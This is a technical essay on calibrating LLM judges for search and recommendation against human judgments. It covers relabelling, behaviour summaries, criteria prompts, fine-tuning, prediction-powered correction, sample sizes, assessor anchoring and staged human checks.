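The framework's separate scores are still useful. GPT-4, an old model by late 2026, had the best explanations, at 4.21 out of 5, but scored only 3.12 for fairness and diversity. Its recommendations were also more concentrated on a few popular items than a conventional recommender's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.73 compared with 0.58 (0 means that every item appears equally often, and 1 means that one item takes every place).

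An LLM can fill in these questionnaires very cheaply, but it isn't clear what the answers mean. In *Yearning for Better Metrics* (2025), Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues paid 76 cents to have GPT-4.1 nano rate 10,003 conversations about films on trust, control, satisfaction and other qualities. The recommenders were all people, yet the model gave them only about 3 out of 5 for humanness. The recommenders may have been half-hearted, or the model's ratings may have been inaccurate. Müller and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the model's, and they leave the question open.

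### Whose preferences an average hides

Suppose a new ranker raises result quality by 0.05 points for 80 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.10 for the rest. The average rises by 0.02, so the team ships the ranker, and one user in five gets worse results. If those users share a language or an unusual taste, the next version may well hurt them again.

Averages hid differences of this kind in several of these studies. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall but disliked its political ones. Without survey answers, Bakhshi and colleagues' model predicted returns fairly well for all users together but much less well for light users. Apple's App Store ranker raised downloads worldwide, but not in about one in nine storefronts.

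The choice of signal also determines how much each person counts. In a log of plays, someone who watches 200 videos a day contributes 20 times as many records as someone who watches 10. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, some of those heavy viewers are watching more than they want to, so their least considered choices could have the most influence on the judge. Weighting each person equally would fix that imbalance, but the majority could still outvote a small group.

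Surveys can exclude people through their selection rules. The MovieLens study invited only people who had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2022, and it left out films with fewer than 20 ratings, so casual users and people who love obscure films had little influence on the results. Bakhshi and colleagues took more care, translating their questions into local languages and including less active users. But they report results for all 18 countries together, so a question that worked well in most countries and badly in one would still look successful.

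## How can a judge be brought closer to people?

A team can bring an LLM judge's judgments closer to people's by changing the labels it returns, the evidence it reads, the question it answers, or the model itself. Changing the labels takes the least work, but it mostly corrects how the judge uses its grading scale. A judge that puts two results in the wrong order needs better evidence, a better question or more training.

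Each method moves the judge towards whichever human signal the team has chosen, including its errors. DoorDash, the delivery company, compared human ratings of its store search with grades from OpenAI's o3-mini. Staff reviewed 35 cases by hand and decided the human rating was wrong in 19 of them, partly because the rating guidelines didn't suit the queries.

### Changing the label

The simplest correction uses a sample of items that both people and the judge have graded. Van den Burg and colleagues use the sample to learn how people usually grade the items that the judge gives each label. They then translate the judge's future labels accordingly, without changing the LLM.

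They do this with ridge regression, which fits a linear equation while penalising large coefficients. Each item has a row in two matrices, **Z** for the judge's labels and **Y** for people's. The row contains a 1 in the column for the chosen label and 0 everywhere else. The method finds the matrix **W** that minimises

‖**ZW** − **Y**‖² + λ‖**W**‖²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

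**W** = (**Z**ᵀ**Z** + λ**I**)⁻¹**Z**ᵀ**Y**

where **I** is the identity matrix. This turns out to be simple counting. **Z**ᵀ**Z** holds the number of times the judge used each label, and **Z**ᵀ**Y** holds the number of times each judge label occurred with each human label. So the entry of **W** for judge label *i* and human label *j* is

(items with judge label *i* and human label *j*) / (items with judge label *i* + λ)

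van den Burg and colleagues set λ to 0.000001, just enough to keep the calculation from failing if the judge never uses a label. The entries are then almost exactly proportions, and the method replaces each judge label with the human label that has the largest one.

Suppose the judge labels 20 items "highly relevant", while people label 6 of them highly relevant, 12 partly relevant and 2 not relevant. "Partly relevant" has the largest share (0.6), so the method changes "highly relevant" to "partly relevant" from then on. The judge now agrees with people on 12 of the 20 items instead of 6. But all 20 items still share one label, so changing that label cannot separate the 6 highly relevant items from the 2 that are not relevant.

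The published results sound more impressive than they are. Van den Burg and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 grading tasks, using about 100 examples per task to learn how to translate the LLMs' judgments into human ones. Agreement with people rose by an average of 142 per cent, but most of that came from two tasks where agreement had started very low. On one, a nurse had labelled many items "not medical" where the LLMs said "non-serious", and correcting for this mismatch raised Claude's agreement from 5.6 to 79.9 per cent. On the other, which graded the fluency of summaries, Llama's agreement rose from 2.6 to 80.2 per cent, a relative gain of about 3,000 per cent. Without those two tasks, the average gain is just under 30 per cent. Claude's median gain across all 29 tasks is about 7 per cent.

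Even a large gain in agreement may not make a judge better at telling good items from bad. On the fluency task, all three models ended up very close to 80 per cent agreement, as we would expect if the translation gave nearly every summary the label people used most often.

None of these text-grading tasks used a live search or recommendation system. Search labels published in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) show what could go wrong in such a system. Llama 3 8B graded 4,412 query-passage pairs from TREC's 2023 round. For each grade Llama gave, the table shows how many passages received each grade from the assessors.

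| Llama's grade | Assessor: 3 | Assessor: 2 | Assessor: 1 | Assessor: 0 | Assessors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 97 | 116 | 122 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 243 | 596 | 682 | 692 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 26 | 72 | 244 | 409 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 10 | 43 | 191 | 771 | 0.30 |

The assessors' most common grade is 0 in every row, so the linear map would change all of Llama's grades to 0. Agreement would rise from 39 to 45 per cent, but the labels would be useless for training or testing a ranker. Replacing each grade with the assessors' average, in the last column, avoids this. It keeps the grades in order and shows that Llama's 3s are only slightly better than its 2s.

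With newer judges too, correction can reduce the error in scores without improving how the judge ranks items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of correcting scores from GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models, using human ratings of chatbot answers and summaries. Fourteen methods significantly reduced the error. The best method overall replaced each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. Yet the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after correction. Most of these methods can't change it much, because they never move a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one.

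Relabelling is therefore most useful when a team needs the overall level of the grades to be right, for example to estimate what share of results are good or to set a pass mark for a filter. It can correct general leniency or strictness, but not a preference for passages that repeat the query's words, because it changes all passages with a given grade in the same way, whether or not they deserved that grade.

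A team could avoid this by learning separate translations for passages that do and don't contain most of the query's words. Van den Burg and colleagues suggest taking the item's content into account as a future extension. Such a correction could reorder items, but only for features the team already suspects.

### Changing the evidence

Some errors happen because the judge lacks information. Someone who types *hello* into a music app might want Adele's song, Lionel Richie's, or something else with the same title, and the query alone doesn't show which.

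*As It Was* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to give Spotify's search judge a short card with each search result, summarising how people have responded to similar queries and results. The judge still considers what the query and result mean, but it can cite the card when a query is ambiguous. For *hello*, the card might show that most people who searched for it played Adele's song.

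The researchers tested the judge on 6,000 pages of search results, using past behaviour to estimate what users preferred. Adding the cards raised the judge's rank correlation with those preferences by about 5 per cent overall and by 91 per cent on what the researchers call disagreement cases. The overall gain was probably smaller because most queries are clear enough without a card. However, the cards and the estimated preferences both came from past behaviour, so a judge that just copied the cards might also have done well.

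Two other results are more convincing. On a set of searches in five languages, the cards raised the correlation with human relevance labels by 15 per cent. The judge with cards also favoured the winner of a live A/B test more consistently, although this was only one test.

All the percentages are relative, so a large gain can still leave a weak correlation. A 91 per cent increase would raise a correlation from 0.20 to only 0.38. Vardasbi and colleagues describe the judge's absolute alignment as moderate.

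The main risk is that the judge will favour whatever was already popular. Penha and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, had earlier criticised evaluations based on past interactions for this reason. Suppose people played an old song 3,000 of the 10,000 times the app showed it, and a new song 8 of the 20 times. A card that lists only plays makes the old song look far better. Listing how often the app showed each song helps, because it reveals that the new song has a higher play rate, at 40 per cent against 30. But with only 20 showings, the new song's true rate could be roughly 20 to 60 per cent.

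The card would be blank for a song that hasn't been released yet, and OpenSearch lists this as a weakness of all judgments based on behaviour. Training a ranker on the judge's grades could also create the same feedback loop as training it on clicks, with familiar songs getting better cards each time.

LLM judges can also give too much weight to an item's label. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model compared pairs of texts with invented dates and sources attached. On one dataset, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" between two texts shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent towards the text labelled as newer, and Gemini's by 4 per cent. Both models also tended to prefer texts labelled as human-written over those of unknown origin.

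A play count is more informative than an invented date, but a judge could still rely on it too heavily. A team can check for this by swapping the cards of two results and counting how often the judgment changes. If the judge's preference moves with the card even to a song unrelated to the query, the judge is relying on the card instead of assessing the result.

A judge can also be given examples of human grading, though the benefits vary a good deal. When van den Burg and colleagues added one human-graded example per label to the prompt, average agreement changed by less than 2 per cent for each model. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had more success with Sarvam-M, an Indian model that graded answers to health questions in three Indian languages. After fine-tuning, and with human-rated examples in its prompt, its correlation with people's ratings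 reached 0.18, which is still weak but higher than GPT-5.5's 0.12. Rescaling the fine-tuned model's scores without those examples didn't produce the same gain.

### Changing the question

Asking a judge for one relevance grade leaves it to decide how much different qualities should count. Farzi's criteria-based judge instead asks about four qualities separately and grades each from 0 to 3:

- exactness, or how precisely the passage answers the query;
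- topicality, or whether it covers the query's whole subject rather than one word of it;
- coverage, or how much of the passage concerns the query and related topics;
- contextual fit, or whether it gives useful background.

A fifth prompt shows the LLM the query, the passage and the four grades, then asks for an overall grade.

One of the test queries was *Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?* According to the first passage, overcooked lobster tails turn tough and chewy. In the second, a cook said that the knuckle has the best meat and that the tail can be chewy. Llama 3 8B graded the passages as follows.

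| | Overcooking passage | Knuckle passage |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | 1 | 1 |
| Topicality | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | 2 | 1 |
| Contextual fit | 2 | 1 |
| Overall grade | 2 | 1 |
| TREC assessor's grade | 2 | 1 |

Neither passage answers the question of whether a lobster's size matters, so both got a 1 for exactness. The first scored higher overall because more of it was about cooking. An engineer who thinks a passage should answer the question to earn a 2 can see where the judge graded differently, and could give exactness more weight. An overall grade alone would make it harder to know what to change.

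Farzi compared this method with UMBRELA's single prompt on the same models. The table shows Kendall's tau between the ranking of search systems based on the judge's grades and the ranking based on the assessors' grades.

| Model | UMBRELA, 2023 data | Four criteria, 2023 data | UMBRELA, 2019 data | Four criteria, 2019 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.862 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.931 | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.871 |
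| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.869 | 0.856 |

Separate criteria clearly helped the smallest and oldest model. The two Llama models gained much less on the 2023 data and did slightly worse on the 2019 data. The method was also more than five times slower than UMBRELA with Llama 3 8B. A team using one of the strongest models of late 2026 might therefore gain little accuracy from separate criteria, though it would still get a more useful explanation of each grade.

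Combining four criteria may not have been what helped. With Llama 3 8B on the 2023 data, the topicality grade alone gave a tau of 0.955, about the same as all four together. Different criteria did best on other datasets, so a team would need human labels to find which ones suit its queries.

The criteria also left the judge too lenient. In the 1,009 cases where Llama's overall grade differed from the assessor's by at least two points, Llama's was too high 92 per cent of the time. Many of the passages that it wrongly graded 2 were on the right subject but missed an important detail of the query. Farzi argues that this leniency affects all the tested systems equally, which would explain why their ranking was still accurate. But a ranker trained on these grades could learn to rank passages highly just for being on the right subject.

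Asking a judge to explain its grade can have a similarly mixed effect. Fernandes and colleagues tested this on legal documents. LLMs asked for a rationale were still too lenient, but their grades produced more accurate and stable rankings of search systems.

People's reasons for their labels can also improve the question put to a judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes three judges at Netflix, each with a written rubric for one essential quality of a recommendation explanation. Another LLM reviews each judge's errors against human labels and proposes a better rubric. When a judge and a person both reject an explanation, a further LLM checks whether they did so for the same reason. Suppose the person rejects it because it gets the plot wrong, but the judge rejects it because it is too long. Their labels agree, but the judge would probably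 approve a shorter explanation with the same mistake, and a model tuned on that judge could learn to write short, inaccurate explanations. Comparing the reasons can help the team catch this before tuning starts.

Automated searches for better rubric wording can also work. *SPLICE* (2026) repeatedly criticises and revises a rubric, keeping the versions whose grades best match human ratings. In tests with six LLM judges of chatbot answers, this worked better than choosing the best of up to 15 independent rewrites. The additions included explicit "default high" guidance, so part of the improvement may have come from correcting the judges' overall strictness, which relabelling can also do.

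Such a search needs human ratings as its target. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarifying rubrics without any human labels, and found that LLM judges agreed more with each other but not with people. It also cites research on essay grading and instruction following in which representative examples, added context and a separate prompt for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics made agreement worse. So adding a rule for every mistake will probably stop helping at some point.

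### Changing the model

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters using many human labels. It can correct errors that nobody has identified or described, as long as the labels contain enough examples of them. It considerably improved two judges mentioned earlier, the one that Christakopoulou and colleagues trained on human grades at Apple and the one that Ziabari and colleagues trained on viewers' choices at Netflix.

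More training doesn't always bring a judge much closer to people. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Sarvam-M and two other open models on human ratings of answers to health questions. Before training, the models' scores covered only about a third of the range that people's did. Afterwards their range was slightly wider than people's, but their average correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Most of the change either exaggerated the models' original preferences or rearranged scores in ways unrelated to people's ratings.

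This result seems to conflict with Apple's, but the tasks were very different. People probably agree more easily on whether an app fits a search query than on whether a medical answer is clear and helpful. Mukherjee and colleagues also had only one combined set of human ratings for the health answers, so they couldn't measure how much people agreed. If people disagreed a lot, no judge could have matched the ratings closely.

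Combining several models is another option, but it removes only the errors that they don't share. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of up to five LLM judges on a second dataset, where three people had rated every answer. On a fairly objective question, whether an answer met the requirements of the task, the average of two judges agreed with two of the people as well as the third person did. For two questions that were more subjective, they estimated that no number of similar judges would reach that level.

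### Which method fixes which error

The right method depends on the error, so a team should first look at where its judge and people disagree. The table lists methods for the errors discussed so far.

| Systematic error | Most promising correction | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Grades are generally too high or too low | Relabel using a sample of human grades | Adding judges with the same tendency |
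| Judge doesn't know what people usually mean by an ambiguous query | Show it a summary of past behaviour | Relabelling |
| Passages get credit for repeating the query's words | Ask separately whether the passage answers the query, or fine-tune on human-graded examples | One relabelling rule for all passages |
| Judge overlooks repetition in a list of recommendations | Ask separately about variety | Grading each item more accurately |
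| Judge misunderstands a company's own grading rules | Fine-tune on human grades, or revise the rubric using people's reasons | Clarifying the rubric without human labels |
| Judge favours familiar items | Add human grades for new and obscure items | Showing it more data on past popularity |

Experiments directly support relabelling to correct general leniency, behaviour summaries to help with ambiguous queries, and fine-tuning to teach a judge a company's own rules. The other corrections follow from how the methods work, but have less direct evidence. For example, asking whether a passage answers the query should make the judge less influenced by repeated words, but Farzi tested this on ordinary passages rather than ones stuffed with query words.

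A team can combine these methods, but it should relabel last. A translation learned for one prompt may be wrong for another, because a new question or a card of past behaviour can change which items the judge grades as a 2. *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a test of a judge applies to the whole combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, output settings and pass mark. If a provider updates the model, the team has to test the judge against people again and probably learn a new translation, even if the prompt stays the same.

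## How much human checking does a tuned system need?

Human grades for about 200 randomly chosen queries are enough to show whether an LLM judge's score is far too high. Reliably telling two similar rankers apart can take well over 1,000 queries. Either way, the team has to repeat the check, because tuning changes the results the judge grades.

### Why one check isn't enough

Testing a judge against people shows how well it grades one ranker's results for one period's queries. Tuning soon changes the ranker. A judge that agreed well with people about the old ranker's results may still overrate many of the pages that the new ranker puts first. The same problem occurs across a whole field in the co-adaptation spiral.

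Content and users change too. Publishers rewrite pages to rank higher, and people start searching in new ways. A furniture shop that tested its judge on product names can't assume the judge will do as well on searches for *small living room*.

The judge may also change, since providers update and retire models, sometimes without notice. Even a new metric can call for a new test, as Fernandes and colleagues' results showed.

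### Correcting the judge's score

A team can measure a judge's error on a small sample and subtract it from the judge's score. The method, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. In its simplest form:

corrected score = judge's average score on all queries + average of (human score − judge's score) on a random sample of queries

Suppose system A is a company's current ranker, and the judge gives it an average of 0.80 over many thousands of queries. People grade its results for a random 200 of those queries and score them 0.14 lower than the judge does on average. The corrected score is 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. If the per-query differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.3/√200, or about 0.04.

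System B is a new version tuned on the judge's grades. The judge gives it 0.83, but people's scores are 0.19 lower, so its corrected score is 0.64. B ranks above A on the judge's scores but below A after the correction.

Each system needs its own correction. If the team had reused A's correction of −0.14 for B, B would have scored 0.69 and appeared to be the better system. A team makes this mistake when it validates a judge once and then keeps tuning the system.

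The reversed order is still uncertain. Suppose people graded both systems on the same 200 queries, and the difference between the two corrections also has a standard deviation of 0.3. Then A's lead of 0.02 has a margin of error of 0.04, so B could easily be the better system. The evidence of drift is stronger, because the gap between the judge and people grew by 0.05, which is more than the margin of error. The team can be fairly confident that some of B's higher score is illusory, even though it can't tell whether B is worse than A.

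### How many queries a comparison takes

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two systems at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs roughly this many queries, with people grading both systems' results for each:

number of queries = 7.84 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

| Real difference | Queries needed, standard deviation 0.3 | Queries needed, standard deviation 0.1 |
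|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 280 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 1,760 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 7,060 | 780 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many queries. The second column requires fewer queries, and it may apply to many close variants. If two rankers show the same results for most queries, the judge makes the same errors on both, and the corrections vary much less from query to query. A team should therefore measure this variation in a small pilot before deciding how many labels to buy.

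The judge has to be good to reduce the number of human labels needed by much. A refinement of the method multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge affects the estimate less. With the best weight and plenty of judged queries, *n* human-labelled queries give an estimate about as precise as *n*/(1 − ρ²) would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores across queries. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 human-labelled queries are equivalent to about 267, and at 0.9 they are equivalent to about 1,050.

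### The correction in search evaluation

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues were the first to apply the method to search, in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024). They used FLAN-UL2 to grade BM25's results on two TREC test sets, then checked how often a 95 per cent interval contained the score based on people's grades. The correction gave reliable intervals with about 30 human-labelled queries. A standard method that used only the human labels needed at least 40 on one test set and was not quite reliable even with 100 on the other.

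The intervals were more reliable, but on one test set they were wider than those from human labels alone, and on the other they were about the same width. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the judge's predictions, the intervals widened but still contained the true score. This is useful because a bad judge makes the result less precise rather than wrong.

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the correction at Amazon to choose between two changes to a shopping app for resellers in India. Customers often mixed Hindi words into their queries, which the search engine handled badly. One version had Claude 3 Sonnet rewrite these queries in plain English. The other also told the model to keep Indian terms such as *kurti*, which appear in product listings. Claude 3 Sonnet also judged the results for 8,400 queries, and experts spent two hours grading the results for another 100.

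The table shows the percentage of the top four results that were relevant, followed by the outcome of a live test. Divekar and Majumder disguised the baseline, so only the differences between versions are meaningful.

| Measure | No rewriting | Plain English | Indian terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet alone | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| People alone, 100 queries | 61.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Corrected score | 55.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
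| Change in daily sales, A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

This case is better evidence for two hours of human grading than for the correction. The correction reversed the judge's order, and the live test gave the same result. However, people's grades alone had already put the plain-English version ahead, by a wider margin. The corrected scores also favoured the other version when Divekar and Majumder counted only the first result or the first two. The paper reports no margin of error for the 0.9-point lead, which could easily be chance on 100 queries.

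Results on public data suggest that adding an LLM judge's grades to human labels has a modest benefit. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) reports a standard error of 4.45 percentage points with 30 human-labelled shopping queries. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given. Those grades cost $946, which is expensive for the equivalent of 18 more human-labelled queries, though grading 3,000 queries worked almost as well. The benefit is uncertain, because *PRECISE* lists a standard error of 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up with the judge's grades included, which would mean no improvement.

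The correction works only if the human-labelled queries are a random sample of the queries being measured. Divekar warns that it can fail if the queries change after people have graded the sample. The correction also applies only to the measurement, so a ranker that has learned to promote overrated pages will keep promoting them until the team retrains it.

### Why people should grade before they see the judge's label

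People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. Showing assessors the LLM's grade and asking them to fix any mistakes can therefore save time but leave some mistakes uncorrected.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether seeing an LLM's labels changes the labels people choose. The 410 paid annotators read excerpts from community conversations, many about vaccines, and marked the themes in each one. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's labels matched the majority's 40 per cent of the time when annotators worked unaided, and 81 to 87 per cent of the time when other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, even when the researchers told them that the suggestions came from AI.

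GPT-4 looked much more accurate than it was when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against labels made without them. Seeing the suggestions didn't save annotators time, though they had an extra question to answer.

Identifying themes is more subjective than grading search results, and trained assessors may be harder to sway than crowd workers. TREC's 2024 round provides some evidence about trained assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* describes two methods in which assessors saw only passages that UMBRELA hadn't graded 0. In one, they didn't know UMBRELA's grades, while in the other, the organisers sorted the passages by grade and told the assessors what each group was. On individual queries, the average tau between the assessors' and UMBRELA's rankings of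 systems was 0.616 when the grades were hidden and 0.718 when they were shown.

This fits the idea that assessors deferred to UMBRELA, but the two methods covered different queries, about 30 each, which could explain part of the gap. The assessors also overruled UMBRELA fairly often, for example lowering 182 passages from a 3 to a 2. When scores were averaged over all queries, showing the grades didn't increase agreement.

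Assessors who start from the LLM's grades and never see the passages it rejected have fewer chances to correct it. The study's conclusion that human editing brings no clear benefit is therefore weak evidence about independent human grading.

Showing assessors an LLM's explanations may make them defer to it more. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels. Checking an explanation takes more effort than accepting one that sounds reasonable. If assessors have to see the LLM's labels, Dietz and colleagues, in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest planting some wrong ones and rewarding people who catch them. A simpler solution is to hide the labels until assessors have graded.

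### Five stages, from the judge to a survey

A team can use cheap checks to discard most of its ideas and save expensive ones for the few that remain:

1. The LLM judge scores every variant, and the team drops those that are clearly worse.
2. People grade results for fresh queries that played no part in tuning, without knowing the judge's grades or which ranker produced each result.
3. An interleaving test compares two rankers on real searches.
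4. An A/B test measures the effect on the whole product.
5. A survey asks some of the users whether the results were what they wanted.

Each stage catches problems that the previous one can miss. Assessors can recognise a page that merely repeats the query, but don't know what each searcher wanted. Live tests use real searchers but mostly measure clicks and sales, so the survey comes last.

Interleaving mixes two rankers' results in one list. In the common "team draft" version, the rankers take turns adding their top remaining result, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Suppose the old ranker's list is P, Q, R and the new one's is R, S, P. The new ranker wins the first toss and adds R, then the old one adds P. The old ranker wins the next toss and adds Q, then the new one adds S, because R is already on the list. The searcher sees R, P, Q, S, and a click on R or S counts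 for the new ranker.

OpenSource Connections' *a b testing with team draft interleaving* (2025) explains that interleaving takes less traffic than an A/B test because every user sees results from both rankers. It also protects users if the new ranker is bad, since half the list still comes from the old one. But it can't show which ranker makes people more likely to return, because everyone has seen a mixture of the two.

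A company can also use an A/B test to check the judge. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running the judge on the test's data to see whether the version it rated higher also did better with users. One match, as with SAER at Amazon, is weak evidence, but a company that runs dozens of tests a year will gradually learn how far to trust its judge.

### Canva's version

Canva, a design company, doesn't have people grade search results because its users search for their own private designs, which its engineers aren't allowed to see. In *How to improve search without looking at queries or results*, Cotterill describes how the company tests its search engine on artificial designs and queries instead. For each test, GPT-4o invents a design, and code and GPT-4o together produce a query for it, sometimes with misspellings or synonyms. Some tests add similar designs that the search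 engine should rank lower.

Here the LLM writes the queries but doesn't grade the results. The correct result is the design that the query was written from, so no judge can overrate a wrong one. This works because someone looking for their own design usually wants one particular item, but it wouldn't work for someone choosing a film.

Canva's engineers can run more than 1,000 of these artificial tests in under ten minutes. They could run over 300 such batches in the two or three days it takes to release a change and complete one interleaving experiment. A/B tests take from several days to several weeks. The company ran several experiments to check whether changes that helped or hurt in the artificial tests had the same effect with users. Cotterill reports "robust alignment" but gives no figures.

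Dietz, Cotterill and colleagues argue that Canva doesn't need people at the first stage as long as its artificial and live tests point in the same direction. That seems reasonable, especially as its search engine contained no LLM at the time. The main risk is the number of attempts. A team that tries 300 changes on the same 1,000 tests will probably find some that work better on GPT-4o's misspellings than on real users' mistakes. This is plausible because GPT-4o had trouble producing varied, realistic misspellings. The live tests should catch such changes, provided Canva keeps running them.

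### When to check again

Whether a team needs new human labels depends on what has changed. If only the judge's model or prompt has changed, the team can run the new judge on results that people have already graded and calculate a new correction within hours. If the ranker, content or queries have changed, the old labels describe results that users no longer see, so people need to grade a fresh sample.

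Some warning signs should also trigger a check:

- the judge's score rises over several releases while live measures stay flat;
- scores approach the maximum, as they did when Clarke and Dietz reordered results by UMBRELA's grades;
- a version that the judge clearly preferred loses an A/B test;
- the judge's mix of grades shifts without an obvious reason.

Gradual changes in what people search for may not produce any of these signs, so a team should also run human checks on a fixed schedule, such as every few months.

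### Safeguards that don't need people

Dietz and colleagues recommend several other protections, including reserving a separate model for evaluation. Valence, a workplace coaching company described in their paper, found that its LLM judge gave inflated scores. It now uses different models to write and score its coaching, and calibrates the scores against human labels. A separate model prevents the near-perfect scores that occur when a ranker sorts by the evaluator's own grades, but different models share many errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched people's (0.44).

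Another option is to take a majority vote among several judges, leaving out any related to the system being tested. This makes one judge's quirks harder to exploit but, like averaging their scores, does not remove errors the judges share.

Hiding the judge's prompt and identity helps a little in a public competition, though Clarke's team exploited UMBRELA without using its prompt. Secrecy gives no protection when a company tunes its own ranker on the judge's grades, because the ranker learns from the grades without access to the prompt.

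Fresh human labels are the strongest of these safeguards because they measure the size of the judge's errors. Dietz and colleagues also suggest testing judges on deliberately altered pages, like the stuffed passages that Alaofi and colleagues used. A team should leave such pages out of the random sample used for the correction.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

An LLM can also simulate a user who browses a site and chooses items over a whole session. This could reveal problems that judging items one at a time would miss, such as a feed that becomes repetitive after ten minutes.

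Early user simulators mostly relied on a prompt and a few examples. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains its simulator on records of real people using a recommender. The model first learns to predict what the site will show after each action. It then considers alternatives to what a person did, compares its own choices with the person's, and learns from the differences. Bougie and colleagues report that the simulated users behaved more like real people than earlier simulators, individually and as a group.

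Newer simulated users are a promising tool for the first stage of checking because they behave more like people than earlier simulators did, but that doesn't make them close enough to replace people. They learn from past behaviour, so they can inherit its faults, including clicks that people regret. That behaviour also doesn't show how people would respond to a ranker that offers them something truly new. And if a team tunes a ranker on simulated users' responses, the ranker can exploit their errors, as it can with an LLM judge.

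A team can apply the same correction to simulated users by measuring their average satisfaction, then adding the average difference in satisfaction between real and simulated users on a random sample. This still requires real people, but possibly fewer of them.

### The objection that people are slow, noisy and expensive

The strongest practical objection to this much checking is that teams adopted LLM judges to avoid it. TREC-8's assessors took about half a minute per document, at a cost of about 17 cents. At those rates, grading ten results for each of 200 queries would take roughly 17 hours and cost about $340 at 1999 prices. Most companies can afford that. Grading ten results for each of 1,760 queries would take nearly 150 hours per system, which is too long for every small change but feasible for a major release.

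Several methods can make a small number of human labels more useful. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) uses an LLM's predictions to choose which documents people should grade. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a small model for each query on one assessor's labels, then uses it to grade the remaining documents. Both methods are useful for completing a fixed test set. But the second needs new human labels for every new query, and labels for deliberately chosen documents don't form the random sample that the simple correction requires.

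Random disagreement between assessors increases the spread, so the team needs more queries, but it doesn't favour either system. Systematic error is more serious. If the assessors make the same mistake each time, as some of TREC's podcast assessors seem to have done, the correction will move a good judge's score towards that mistake. That is a reason to have two people grade part of the sample and to finish with tests on real users.

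The slowness of human checking matters less if people check only the versions that a team is about to release. Spotify's engineers say that skipping a live experiment can be very damaging if a serious fault goes unnoticed.

Small teams still can't verify every small improvement, but they can compare the current ranker with the one they used a year ago. If ten releases each made results worse by 0.01, detecting any one of those losses would take about 7,000 queries. Detecting the combined loss of 0.10 would take about 70 if the spread stayed at 0.3.
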